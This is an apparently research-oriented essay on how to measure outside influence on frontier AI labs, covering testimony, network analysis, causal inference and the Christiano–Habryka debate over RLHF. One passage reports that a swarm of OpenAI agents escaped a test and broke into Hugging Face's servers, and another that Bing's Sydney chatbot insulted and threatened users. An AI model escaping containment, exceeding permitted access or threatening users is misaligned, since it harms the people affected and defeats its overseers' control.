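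Some groups get what they want with little lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* (August 2026) used a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, and included organisations that lobbied little or not at all. The larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. On Covid policy, business groups and economically important sectors also did better. The leaders were reporting their own success, so the survey may overstate how well the large organisations did. Still, the result fits what Dür calls structural power, in which decision-makers look after certain interests, without being asked, because of what those interests might do, such as invest elsewhere.

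Large customers, investors and governments can probably influence a frontier lab's decisions without giving it advice, because the lab doesn't want to upset them. An interviewer should therefore ask whom the lab was worried about upsetting, as well as who advised it.

Statistical methods have not made testimony unnecessary. *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, a review, found only one study that identified what lobbying had changed compared with no lobbying, and that study covered one issue in one setting. The review recommends looking into expert judgement and panels of skilled forecasters instead, both of which also rely on asking people.

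### Who will still talk

Employees of frontier labs risk more than embarrassment when they answer an interviewer's questions. In June 2024, thirteen people who had worked at these companies signed a public letter asking for the right to warn about dangers. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* quotes their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline may help an employee who wants the company to fix something, but it doesn't help an outsider learn how the company made a decision.

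When a dispute does become public, often only one side describes it in detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, gave a long account of his dismissal on a podcast. The blogger thezvi relayed it in *OpenAI #8*, warning that this was only Aschenbrenner's side and noting that OpenAI had not responded in over a week. That silence is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because companies seldom discuss dismissals in public, whether the former employee is right or wrong.

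OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 produced more evidence from both sides, but still not enough to settle what happened. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of the researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

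The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October. A week later the three published a four-page letter, which they had addressed to OpenAI's safety committees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied mishandling information and denied having leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
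- Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. He said he believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

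OpenAI gives a different account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a 9 October statement in which the company said it had fired the researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its denial that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also denied it was abandoning its safety commitments.

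All this coverage relies on two sources, the researchers and OpenAI, and both have a great deal to lose. The researchers need future employers to trust them with secrets. OpenAI needs the public to believe that it welcomes criticism, and it has given no specific account of what the three did. Some of the facts would be easy to check if the parties allowed it. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a dated record. METR presumably still has whatever Korbak sent, and an independent reviewer could compare it with OpenAI's rules on what he could share. Korbak's account of a conversation will be much harder to confirm, because only the people in the meeting heard it.

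The three researchers wrote that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They have an obvious interest in that being true, but it is plausible even if OpenAI's version is right. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did can't know which conversations with outsiders are safe, so the cautious response is to have fewer. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving auditors such as METR less access.

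People who deal with outsiders every week are the best witnesses to informal outside influence, but they are also the most likely to stop talking. Those still willing to talk will tend to be former employees with a grievance or executives who have permission. Current employees also now have a reason to play down their outside contacts. If an OpenAI researcher says in December 2026 that nobody outside the company affected a decision, that is weaker evidence than the same answer given before October. An interviewer can reduce the problem by asking about older decisions, speaking to the outsiders first, and asking employees only to confirm dates she already has.

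## What social network analysis can and cannot show

Social network analysis maps who has had contact with whom. It can draw on the public traces that lab employees leave even when they stop talking to interviewers, such as papers signed with outsiders, job changes, conference talks and forum replies. It can cover hundreds of people and doesn't depend on anyone's memory or candour. Showing that those contacts influenced a decision is harder.

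### Building the network

The investigator first chooses the nodes, which are people or organisations, and decides what counts as a tie between them. A tie might be a joint paper, a period at the same employer, a seat on an advisory board, a workshop both attended, or a reply on a forum. Each tie needs a date, and preferably an end date. Holden Karnofsky's tie to Anthropic in 2023, for example, differed in kind from his tie after he joined the company. A map that merges all the years would show both as the same line.

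Many records show that people contributed to the same paper or attended the same event, but not whether they dealt with each other. These records form a two-mode network, which has two kinds of node, such as people and papers, and ties only between nodes of different kinds. Analysts usually convert it into an ordinary network by linking everybody who shares a paper or an event, which can create ties between people who never had contact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names about 30 civil-society organisations among its reviewers, including GovAI and RAND, and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Converting that list would produce about 540 ties between civil society and industry, although two reviewers can comment on the same draft without meeting.

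One remedy is to give less weight to ties from long lists of names. In *What Holds AI Safety Together*, a co-authorship map made by social science PhD students, a paper with n authors adds 1/√(n − 1) to the tie between each pair. A two-author paper therefore adds 1 to the pair's tie, while a 20-author paper adds about 0.23 to each tie.

Analysts then measure each node's position. Suppose five researchers at a lab have each written papers with all the others, five outsiders have done the same, and Maya has written one paper with a lab researcher and a separate one with an outsider. Her degree, the number of people she has ties to, is 2, the lowest of anyone's. Her betweenness centrality, which counts how often she lies on the shortest path between two other people, is the highest. There are 25 pairs of one lab researcher and one outsider, and every path between them runs through Maya, so she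 scores 25, while her two co-authors score 24 each.

High betweenness shows where an idea could have entered the lab, but not whether one did. Maya, for example, may have written both papers about chip efficiency rather than the subject of the lab's decision.

### What the records leave out

Published papers are the easiest source to use, but they cover researchers much better than executives and show only what a company chose to publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, but it also covered Meta, Microsoft and six universities, included more years and defined the subject more broadly. Network maps built from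 these two collections could look very different.

Small technical choices can also remove a lab from a network map. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) linked two institutions only if they had written more than five papers together. Google and Meta do not appear on its map, although both publish many papers with universities.

Datasets rarely record dinners, phone calls, private messages or marriages, so a missing link between two people in a network map is weak evidence that they never spoke. Demis Hassabis's email to Elon Musk directly connected the leaders of two labs, yet it stayed hidden for years.

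Researchers can still use a network map to decide whom to interview and to spot witnesses who may have got the same story from each other.

### Why friends agree

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, begin with the familiar parental question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey's example inspired him. But they might have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because they met on roller coasters, which appeal to the same taste for danger. They might also both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, as it collapses and jumping is safer than staying. Stopping Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey's example influenced him.

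If an Anthropic researcher supports a strict testing policy and has several friends in the safety community, they may have persuaded her. Or she may have befriended them because she was already worried about AI, and support the policy for the same reason. This is homophily, the tendency of people who are already alike to form ties. She and her friends may also share an environment, and all have become more cautious after seeing the same model do something alarming.

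The hidden similarity can be an experience rather than an opinion. In an example from *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), two students become friends because both have recently been injured, and both gain weight because of their injuries. Someone who didn't know about the injuries might think that one student's weight gain had caused the other's.

### One hundred researchers

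A hypothetical lab shows how large the resulting error can be. Of its 100 researchers, 60 were worried about AI risk before they met anyone in the safety community. Fifty of these worried researchers now have ties to the community, as do 10 of the 40 unworried ones. With or without ties, 80 percent of worried researchers back a proposed safety policy, compared with 20 percent of unworried ones.

| | Worried | Unworried | Who backs the policy | Support |
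|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community ties | 50 | 10 | 40 + 2 = 42 of 60 | 70% |
| No ties | 10 | 30 | 8 + 6 = 14 of 40 | 35% |

Support for the policy is twice as high among researchers with ties as among those without, although nobody influenced anybody. The gap disappears if we compare only worried researchers, because 80 percent of them back the policy whether or not they have ties.

That comparison requires an accurate measure of worry. Suppose a survey puts 20 percent of people in the wrong category, regardless of their ties. Among those classed as worried, support would be 77 percent for researchers with ties and 54 percent for the rest. Among those classed as unworried, the figures would be 53 and 25 percent. Even after controlling for worry, ties would still appear to raise support by more than 20 points.

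Controlling for worry can also hide real influence. Suppose instead that 20 of the 50 worried researchers with ties had become worried through people they met in the community. Without those meetings, 20 percent of them would have backed the policy instead of 80 percent, so the community would be responsible for 12 of the 56 supporters. The table would look the same, and comparing worried researchers with one another would again show no effect. To tell the two cases apart, the investigator needs to know whether the worry or the ties came first.

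### The reflection problem

Economists faced this difficulty when they studied schools and neighbourhoods. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, distinguishes three reasons why members of a group behave alike. In an endogenous interaction, people respond to what the others do, as when a researcher supports a policy because her colleagues do. In a contextual interaction, they respond to what the others are like, so she might become more cautious because many of her colleagues trained as biologists, whatever those colleagues think of the policy. In correlated effects, members behave alike because they have similar backgrounds or face the same conditions, without any social influence.

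The difference matters to anyone trying to change a lab. If researchers respond to one another's opinions, persuading ten of them will also change some of their colleagues' minds, and those colleagues may then strengthen the views of the first ten. Under the other two explanations, there would be no such feedback.

A group's average opinion is made up of its members' opinions, so it is hard to tell whether the average affects the members. Manski called this the reflection problem. His lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. However many people and mirrors they watched, somebody who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image caused the person's movements, the person caused the image's, or something else caused both.

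A simplified version of the model in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows why. Let y be a researcher's support for a policy, m the average support in her group, and z how worried she is about AI:

y = βm + γz

Here β is the strength of the group's influence and γ is the effect of her own worry. Suppose that everyone in a group is equally worried, though some groups are more worried than others. Averaging over the group gives m = βm + γz, and therefore:

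m = γz / (1 − β)

Average support is 0.4z both when the group has no influence (β = 0) and γ is 0.4, and when the group has strong influence (β = 0.5) and γ is 0.2. Labs in these two situations would produce identical data, no matter how many researchers they employed.

Manski found that group influence is easier to detect when the characteristics that define the groups are moderately related to those that affect behaviour directly. The two sets of characteristics can't be independent, and neither can determine the other. Even then, the investigator has to know which group matters. A researcher at Google DeepMind might be influenced by her team, by people she knew at university or by LessWrong, and data on opinions alone can't show which. Manski recommends asking people, so network analysis can't fully replace testimony.

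### Why dates and directions are not enough

Shalizi and Thomas proved that dated ties can't establish influence when people form ties because of a trait that nobody has measured. In that case, an outsider's opinion in January could predict her friend's opinion in June even if she had not influenced the friend.

Suppose Ben writes about AI safety and his friend Ana works at a lab. Ben's opinions in January partly reflect his temperament, such as how readily he takes speculative dangers seriously. People tend to befriend others like themselves, so Ana is more likely to share that temperament, which affects her opinions in June. Ben's January opinions will therefore help to predict Ana's June opinions even if the two have only ever talked about rock climbing. Controlling for Ana's January opinions doesn't remove the problem, because her temperament may keep changing her mind during the spring.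 Adding more people or more years of data doesn't help either. To separate influence from similarity, the investigator has to measure the traits that shape people's opinions or those that shape their friendships, or else make strong assumptions about how influence works.

Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler suggested looking for influence in one-sided friendships. If a lab researcher names a blogger as a friend but the blogger doesn't name her, his opinions should predict hers better than hers predict his. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. Over 5,000 runs, the estimated effect was larger in the supposed direction of influence about 77 percent of the time, when a fair test would have given 50 percent. The simulated people preferred to name friends with typical traits, so those who were named differed systematically from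 those who named them. Bloggers with large audiences probably differ from their readers too.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In another simulation, people copied randomly chosen neighbours, most of whom were of their own social type. After a few thousand rounds, choices correlated with type, although type had no effect on choice. A sceptic who says cautious people naturally favour safety policies may therefore be looking at the results of persuasion.

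### The Yahoo study

The best-known attempt to measure how often similarity between friends is mistaken for influence is Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*. They studied 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger, using daily records of who adopted Yahoo! Go, a mobile service launched in July 2007. After five months, the share of adopters was five times as high among adopters' contacts as among other users' contacts. Friends also tended to adopt within two days of each other. Many earlier studies had treated such patterns as evidence of influence.

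To see how much of this was homophily, the researchers estimated each user's chance of having a friend who had already adopted, using 46 measures of the user and the user's network, including age, location, phone type and how often the user read news or sport. They then paired each user who had such a friend with a user who was equally likely to have one but did not, and compared how many in each group adopted.

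Simpler methods in effect compare users with a randomly chosen group. By that comparison, users with an adopter friend looked nine times as likely to adopt in the first fortnight, but compared with the matched group they looked about three times as likely. Overall, the simpler methods overstated influence by 300 to 700 percent. Influence could explain at most 49.8 percent of adoption among people with adopter friends, and homophily explained the rest.

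The 49.8 percent is an upper limit on influence because the 46 measures may not have captured every similarity. Shalizi and Thomas make the same point about unmeasured traits. A study of a frontier lab would have much more trouble ruling out such similarities, because it would cover only a few hundred researchers and have perhaps four or five facts about each.

The error was also largest just after the launch, because early adopters resembled one another more than later ones did. The first people to support an unusual safety policy are probably also more alike than later supporters. Anyone inferring influence from a map of who backed responsible scaling policies in early 2023 would be especially likely to overestimate it.

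### Maps of AI safety

Of the published maps, *What Holds AI Safety Together* comes closest to covering labs and outsiders. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but they rank well below the leading universities on eigenvector centrality, a score that gives more credit for ties to well-connected institutions. Authors with more than one affiliation across the papers made up fewer than 10 percent of all authors but over 60 percent of the top quarter by betweenness. Most of these authors had changed jobs mid-career.

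This suggests that people who move between institutions connect the labs to everyone else, which fits the explanation that labs acquire ideas by hiring. But the students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists popular in the community. One commenter suggested adding papers from fellowship programmes, which might more than double the collection, and noted that these programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. If fellows list their universities as their affiliations, universities will look more central than they are. The students say they are studying "collaboration structure rather than influence".

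Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied a different division, between researchers working on severe future risks and those working on present harms such as bias. They selected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. They call this homophily, but the figure doesn't show how the pattern arose. Part of the figure comes from the method. The study classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so a joint paper creates a tie between two people and also makes their labels more alike.

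They also found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was still 52.9 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network and isn't evidence of a few powerful brokers. The study leaves out preprints and companies' technical reports, where labs publish much of their safety work.

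In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did include preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. They had a language model score how far each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Together the two studies are good evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart. Neither contains data on what any lab decided, so they can't show that labs listen to the safety side and ignore the ethics side. People at a company can read a paper closely without writing with its authors or citing them.

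Citations have a direction, so they can suggest which way ideas flow, though people also cite papers to criticise them or because everyone else does. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) describes earlier evidence that other researchers cite papers from large technology companies disproportionately often, which suggests that ideas flow from companies to outsiders.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), is the fullest account of the AI safety community itself, though it is not a network map. It examines how the community maintains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models at a technology company. It argues that members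 spread through industry, universities and policy organisations ensure that the community keeps contributing to public debate about AI. This is evidence that the community has a route into labs and influences debate, but not that it changed any decision. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study to support the claim that a small group has outsized influence on policy. That claim is stronger and would need evidence about particular policies.

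*A Genealogy of AI Safety* could be a starting point for adding dates to these maps. It lists 323 events, 129 actors and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, and reports that money and research attention seldom moved together, with one often following the other by years. A map that combined a 2017 grant with a 2021 paper could easily make them look like part of the same activity.

### Better designs

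To study responsible scaling policies, an investigator could record who knew whom at the end of 2022, before Beth Barnes's talk and Anthropic's first public plan. Agreement about the published proposals could not have caused those ties, but some older similarity might have, so the investigator should also measure opinions several times.

Suppose that over a year, support for a policy rises from 40 to 60 percent among lab researchers who gain a contact in the community, and from 40 to 52 percent among similar colleagues who don't. The contact explains at most 8 points of the 20-point rise, unless the new supporters also persuaded colleagues without a contact, in which case the effect is larger than the comparison suggests. People whose minds are already changing may also seek out new contacts. One sign of this would be faster-rising support in the first group before the contacts began.

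Unplanned changes in contact are better still. Aral and colleagues mention studies of Dartmouth College students who were randomly assigned roommates. Similar changes might occur when a lab moves its teams to different floors, or when a workshop with too many applicants draws lots. Aral and colleagues warn that such cases are rare and that seemingly accidental events often have hidden causes. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 probably reduced contact between its staff and outsiders. But it would make a poor natural experiment, because it may also have changed what employees thought of the company and what they were willing to say in a survey.

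Even a perfectly run lottery gives an imprecise estimate when few people enter. If 60 of 120 applicants won places at a workshop, and 55 percent of the winners later backed a policy against 45 percent of the losers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −8 to +28 points. The workshop might have had a large effect or none. Even a clear result would only be about researchers' opinions. Executives usually make the decision, which is one reason to compare whole labs as well.

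Investigators can also check whether their method finds influence where none is possible. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher showed in 2008 that a common method for detecting social contagion could find it in teenagers' height. At a lab, investigators could check whether community ties predict something settled before the ties existed, such as what a researcher studied at university. If the ties predict her degree about as well as they predict her views on safety policy, they probably reflect similarity rather than influence. Felix Elwert and Christakis used a related idea when they compared how men fared after the death of a wife and after the death of a former wife. Investigators could similarly compare how much a researcher agrees with an outsider she still talks to and how much she agrees with one she lost touch with before the policy came up.

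Finally, the investigator should test whether the lab influenced the community. A sudden change of position at a lab, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026, offers a good opportunity. Many people in the community had written about such commitments before then, so there is a dated record of their earlier views. An investigator could pair people who held similar views in 2025, one with close ties to Anthropic's staff and one without, and compare what they wrote in the months after the change. If those with ties adopted Anthropic's position more often, the company probably influenced some of them, although they may also have been more inclined to trust it from the start. Dated messages from Anthropic's staff in 2025 could show whether anyone in the community had argued for the change before the company made it.

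## Estimating what the lab would have done anyway

Even if such messages exist and show that an outsider convinced Anthropic's leaders to drop the pause, the leaders might have dropped it without her. Any claim that a decision depended on an outsider compares what happened with what would have happened without that person. Nobody can observe the alternative, so the investigator has to estimate it.

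It helps to ask separately whether the lab would have made the decision at all, when, and in what form. Without METR, Anthropic might still have published a responsible scaling policy (RSP), but a month later or with vaguer thresholds. Showing that some policy was bound to appear answers only the first question. Either the delay or the missing detail might have been important and the other trivial.

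### The probability of necessity

Epidemiologists and courts have a measure for the first question. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would have been absent without a certain cause, given that both in fact occurred. A court might ask it about a worker who breathed in a chemical and then fell ill. We can ask it about a lab that heard an argument and then adopted a policy. Under two assumptions, it equals:

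(P(adopt | exposed) − P(adopt | unexposed)) / P(adopt | exposed)

In a hypothetical group of ten labs, outsiders urge five to adopt a testing policy, and four do. Nobody approaches the other five, and two adopt it anyway. The formula gives (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5. At the unexposed rate, two of the five exposed labs would have adopted the policy anyway, so the outsiders account for two of the four adoptions. Courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk, which is equivalent to a probability above one half that the exposure caused the harm. The outsiders exactly doubled the adoption rate, so they would fall just short of that standard.

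The first assumption, no confounding, means that the labs the outsiders approached were no more inclined to adopt the policy than the other labs. The second, monotonicity, means that the urging never dissuaded a lab from adopting it. Tian and Pearl work out what happens when either assumption fails.

If the urging could have led some labs to refuse, 0.5 becomes a minimum, and the true figure could be as high as 0.75. For every lab that refused because of the urging, the outsiders must have won over another, or the exposed group would not have reached four. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) allows for decisions that depend partly on chance, such as who happened to attend a meeting. Its version of monotonicity requires only that exposure never lowers the chance of adoption.

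Confounding is a bigger problem. Suppose three of the four exposed adopters had founders who were already worried about AI and would have adopted the policy unprompted. The probability of necessity is then 0.25. Tian and Pearl's correction would lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.25, but it requires knowing how many labs would have adopted the policy if nobody had approached any of them. A medical researcher can get that number from an experiment, but for labs it is what we were trying to find out in the first place.

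The formula also treats adoption as all or nothing, so we can't use it to estimate what form a lab's action would have taken. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the measure to outcomes with several ordered levels. Suppose that 50 percent of exposed labs adopt a strong policy, 30 percent a weak one and 20 percent none, while the figures for unexposed labs are 20, 20 and 60. Under the same two assumptions, there is a 60 percent chance that an exposed lab with a strong policy would have had a weak one or none without the outsiders. The chance that it would have had none is between 20 and 60 percent, because we can't tell from the figures how many of the strong policies would otherwise have been weak and how many wouldn't have existed.

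### Why a handful of labs is too few

The estimate is fragile even with ten labs, which is a generous number. It would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 if one more unexposed lab had adopted the policy, and rise to 0.75 if one fewer had. If the urging had no effect and six of the ten labs would have adopted the policy anyway, choosing the exposed labs at random would still put at least four of those six in the exposed group about 26 percent of the time.

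Labs also copy one another. If both unexposed adopters were imitating the exposed ones, the outsiders were indirectly behind all six adoptions, but the formula attributes only two to them. Imitation within the exposed group makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If three of the four exposed adopters followed the first, we have seen outsiders persuade only one lab.

The founders' earlier views are probably the worst problem in comparing exposed and unexposed labs. In *Paul Christiano*, an October 2023 podcast by Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano described his efforts to get labs to adopt RSPs. He said that people who found catastrophic harm plausible within about five years were more interested, and that the list of such labs wasn't long. Those people also tend to have the most friends in the safety community, so the comparison is partly between worried and unworried founders.

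Because there are so few labs, estimates have to rely mostly on close study of individual cases. The most thoroughly debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### How RLHF came about

Christiano gives the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the idea in 2015, when most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train an AI on expensive human judgements. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered starting with a program in place of human judges. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people would be more compelling, and the project went surprisingly well.

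Language models were harder. Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time, and in 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, then used it in OpenAI's products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

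He was an employee for most of this story, so it isn't a case of outside advice. His case tests the claim that the safety community changed the labs through the people the labs hired. Many in the community regret RLHF because they think it made AI profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

Christiano disagreed, arguing in 2023 that RLHF was not then very important to companies' income, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many obvious faults. He said RLHF would matter more as models improved, but that it was becoming "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would do it. He added that safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so they should be expected to account for little of its progress.

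In a footnote he added long afterwards, he made what he called a wild guess about his own effect. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top 10. He also thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

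### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that he was very confused by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He estimated that ChatGPT, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

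He also denied that RLHF was overdetermined. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The gap was nearly two and a half years, which helps his argument.

DeepMind is a partial exception. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, it described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. But Irving had moved there from OpenAI by then, so Sparrow is hardly an independent invention. Habryka had asked to see an RLHF team that did not descend from Christiano's colleagues, and DeepMind's team isn't one.

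Christiano thought that without him, John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Habryka was unconvinced, arguing that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would remove a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

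This part of the exchange shows how hard it is to find an independent inventor in a small field. Merton pointed out that some scientists stop working on a problem when somebody else publishes. OpenAI had published its method by 2020, so others may have stopped developing their own. That makes the lack of a rival pipeline weaker evidence that nobody else would have built one.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

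The $10 billion figure seemed absurd to Christiano at first. He objected that effects assigned Habryka's way would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment, and asked how much investment Habryka thought there was.

Habryka guessed that AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies like Google and Microsoft spent internally. He thought a year's investment could vary by about half, and that about half of that variation depended on how well products did. That came to $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of it. He thought that share was reasonable for by far the most successful AI product yet.

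Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. Under that definition, $10 billion was only 2 to 5 percent of the total, and Christiano was "probably happy to agree". He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, and that a one-year increase would bring it less than one week closer. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

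Habryka estimated the effect at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and might shorten timelines three to five times as much per dollar. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Neither man had data for these multipliers, and both said they were guessing. Another commenter thought even the total was inflated and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies in 2023, which would make $10 billion a fifth of the total.

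Habryka and Christiano seemed to disagree hugely at first but ended with ranges a few weeks apart. Those ranges are for ChatGPT, though, and the argument had begun with RLHF. To estimate RLHF's effect, we have to multiply each range by the share of ChatGPT's effect that depended on RLHF. Habryka said at least half, which puts the time lost to RLHF research at four to eight weeks or more. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues, in which the model learns to imitate examples, would have had a very similar effect. If we take his share as 10 percent, the result is about one to three days.

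Christiano's backup explanation has a similar gap. He said that ChatGPT made such an impression because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so on this view ChatGPT brought the shock forward by three and a half months. But Schulman told Patel in a May 2024 interview that OpenAI made the first usable versions of GPT-4 with the methods it had developed for its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is therefore a good substitute for ChatGPT if OpenAI still had RLHF, but a worse one if it didn't.

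### What happened next

Some evidence was already available when they argued. OpenAI had released two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and only the second used reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter who used OpenAI's models most days agreed and said the big jump had come earlier, with 002. Another, who had tried to hold interesting conversations with 002, found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out.

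This is close to a natural experiment, but the two models may have learned from different data, and OpenAI had trained 002 on outputs that people had rated highly. Depending on whether people count that as human feedback, they will conclude either that both models used the idea or that the alternative to RLHF worked quite well.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known to users as Sydney, that soon began insulting and threatening them. Habryka took this as evidence for his side, because if Microsoft had used the next best technology after RLHF, as the writer Gwern guessed, that technology had produced something no company could sell. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that 002 and Google's LaMDA did not, and neither of those used RLHF. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so it is only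 weak evidence for Habryka's view.

Schulman's account gives us somewhat more reason to agree with Christiano. Asked whether anybody could have made ChatGPT through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, he told Patel that somebody with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close". He said a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, but several rounds in which people corrected the model's own outputs could have got "pretty close", though with "non-trivial" work. He also pointed out that Google already had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, which it had aimed more at entertainment than at useful work. Schulman knew the system better than either debater, and his answer partly supports both of them, since he described the substitute as looking "a bit more like RL".

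RLHF spread fast after ChatGPT. By the time of *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a survey of more than 250 papers, it had become the industry's default method, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had used it on GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2. This adoption shows that RLHF was valuable, but not that these companies would have thought of it themselves, because by then they could all see that it worked.

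The evidence from alternatives to RLHF is just as ambiguous. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* (2024) lists several newer methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from people's choices between answers without training a separate model to predict those choices. If researchers could find several substitutes within a couple of years, RLHF was probably not the only way to make a good chatbot. But DPO was derived from the mathematics of RLHF, so it might not have existed without RLHF. The same article reports that after 17 months nobody had fully reproduced ChatGPT's fine-tuning in the open, which suggests that doing it well was harder than describing it.

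Several commenters mainly credited ChatGPT's success to its free and simple chat interface. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives some independent support for the idea that presentation affects how clever a model seems. It notes that users used to reasoning models may think a model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly.

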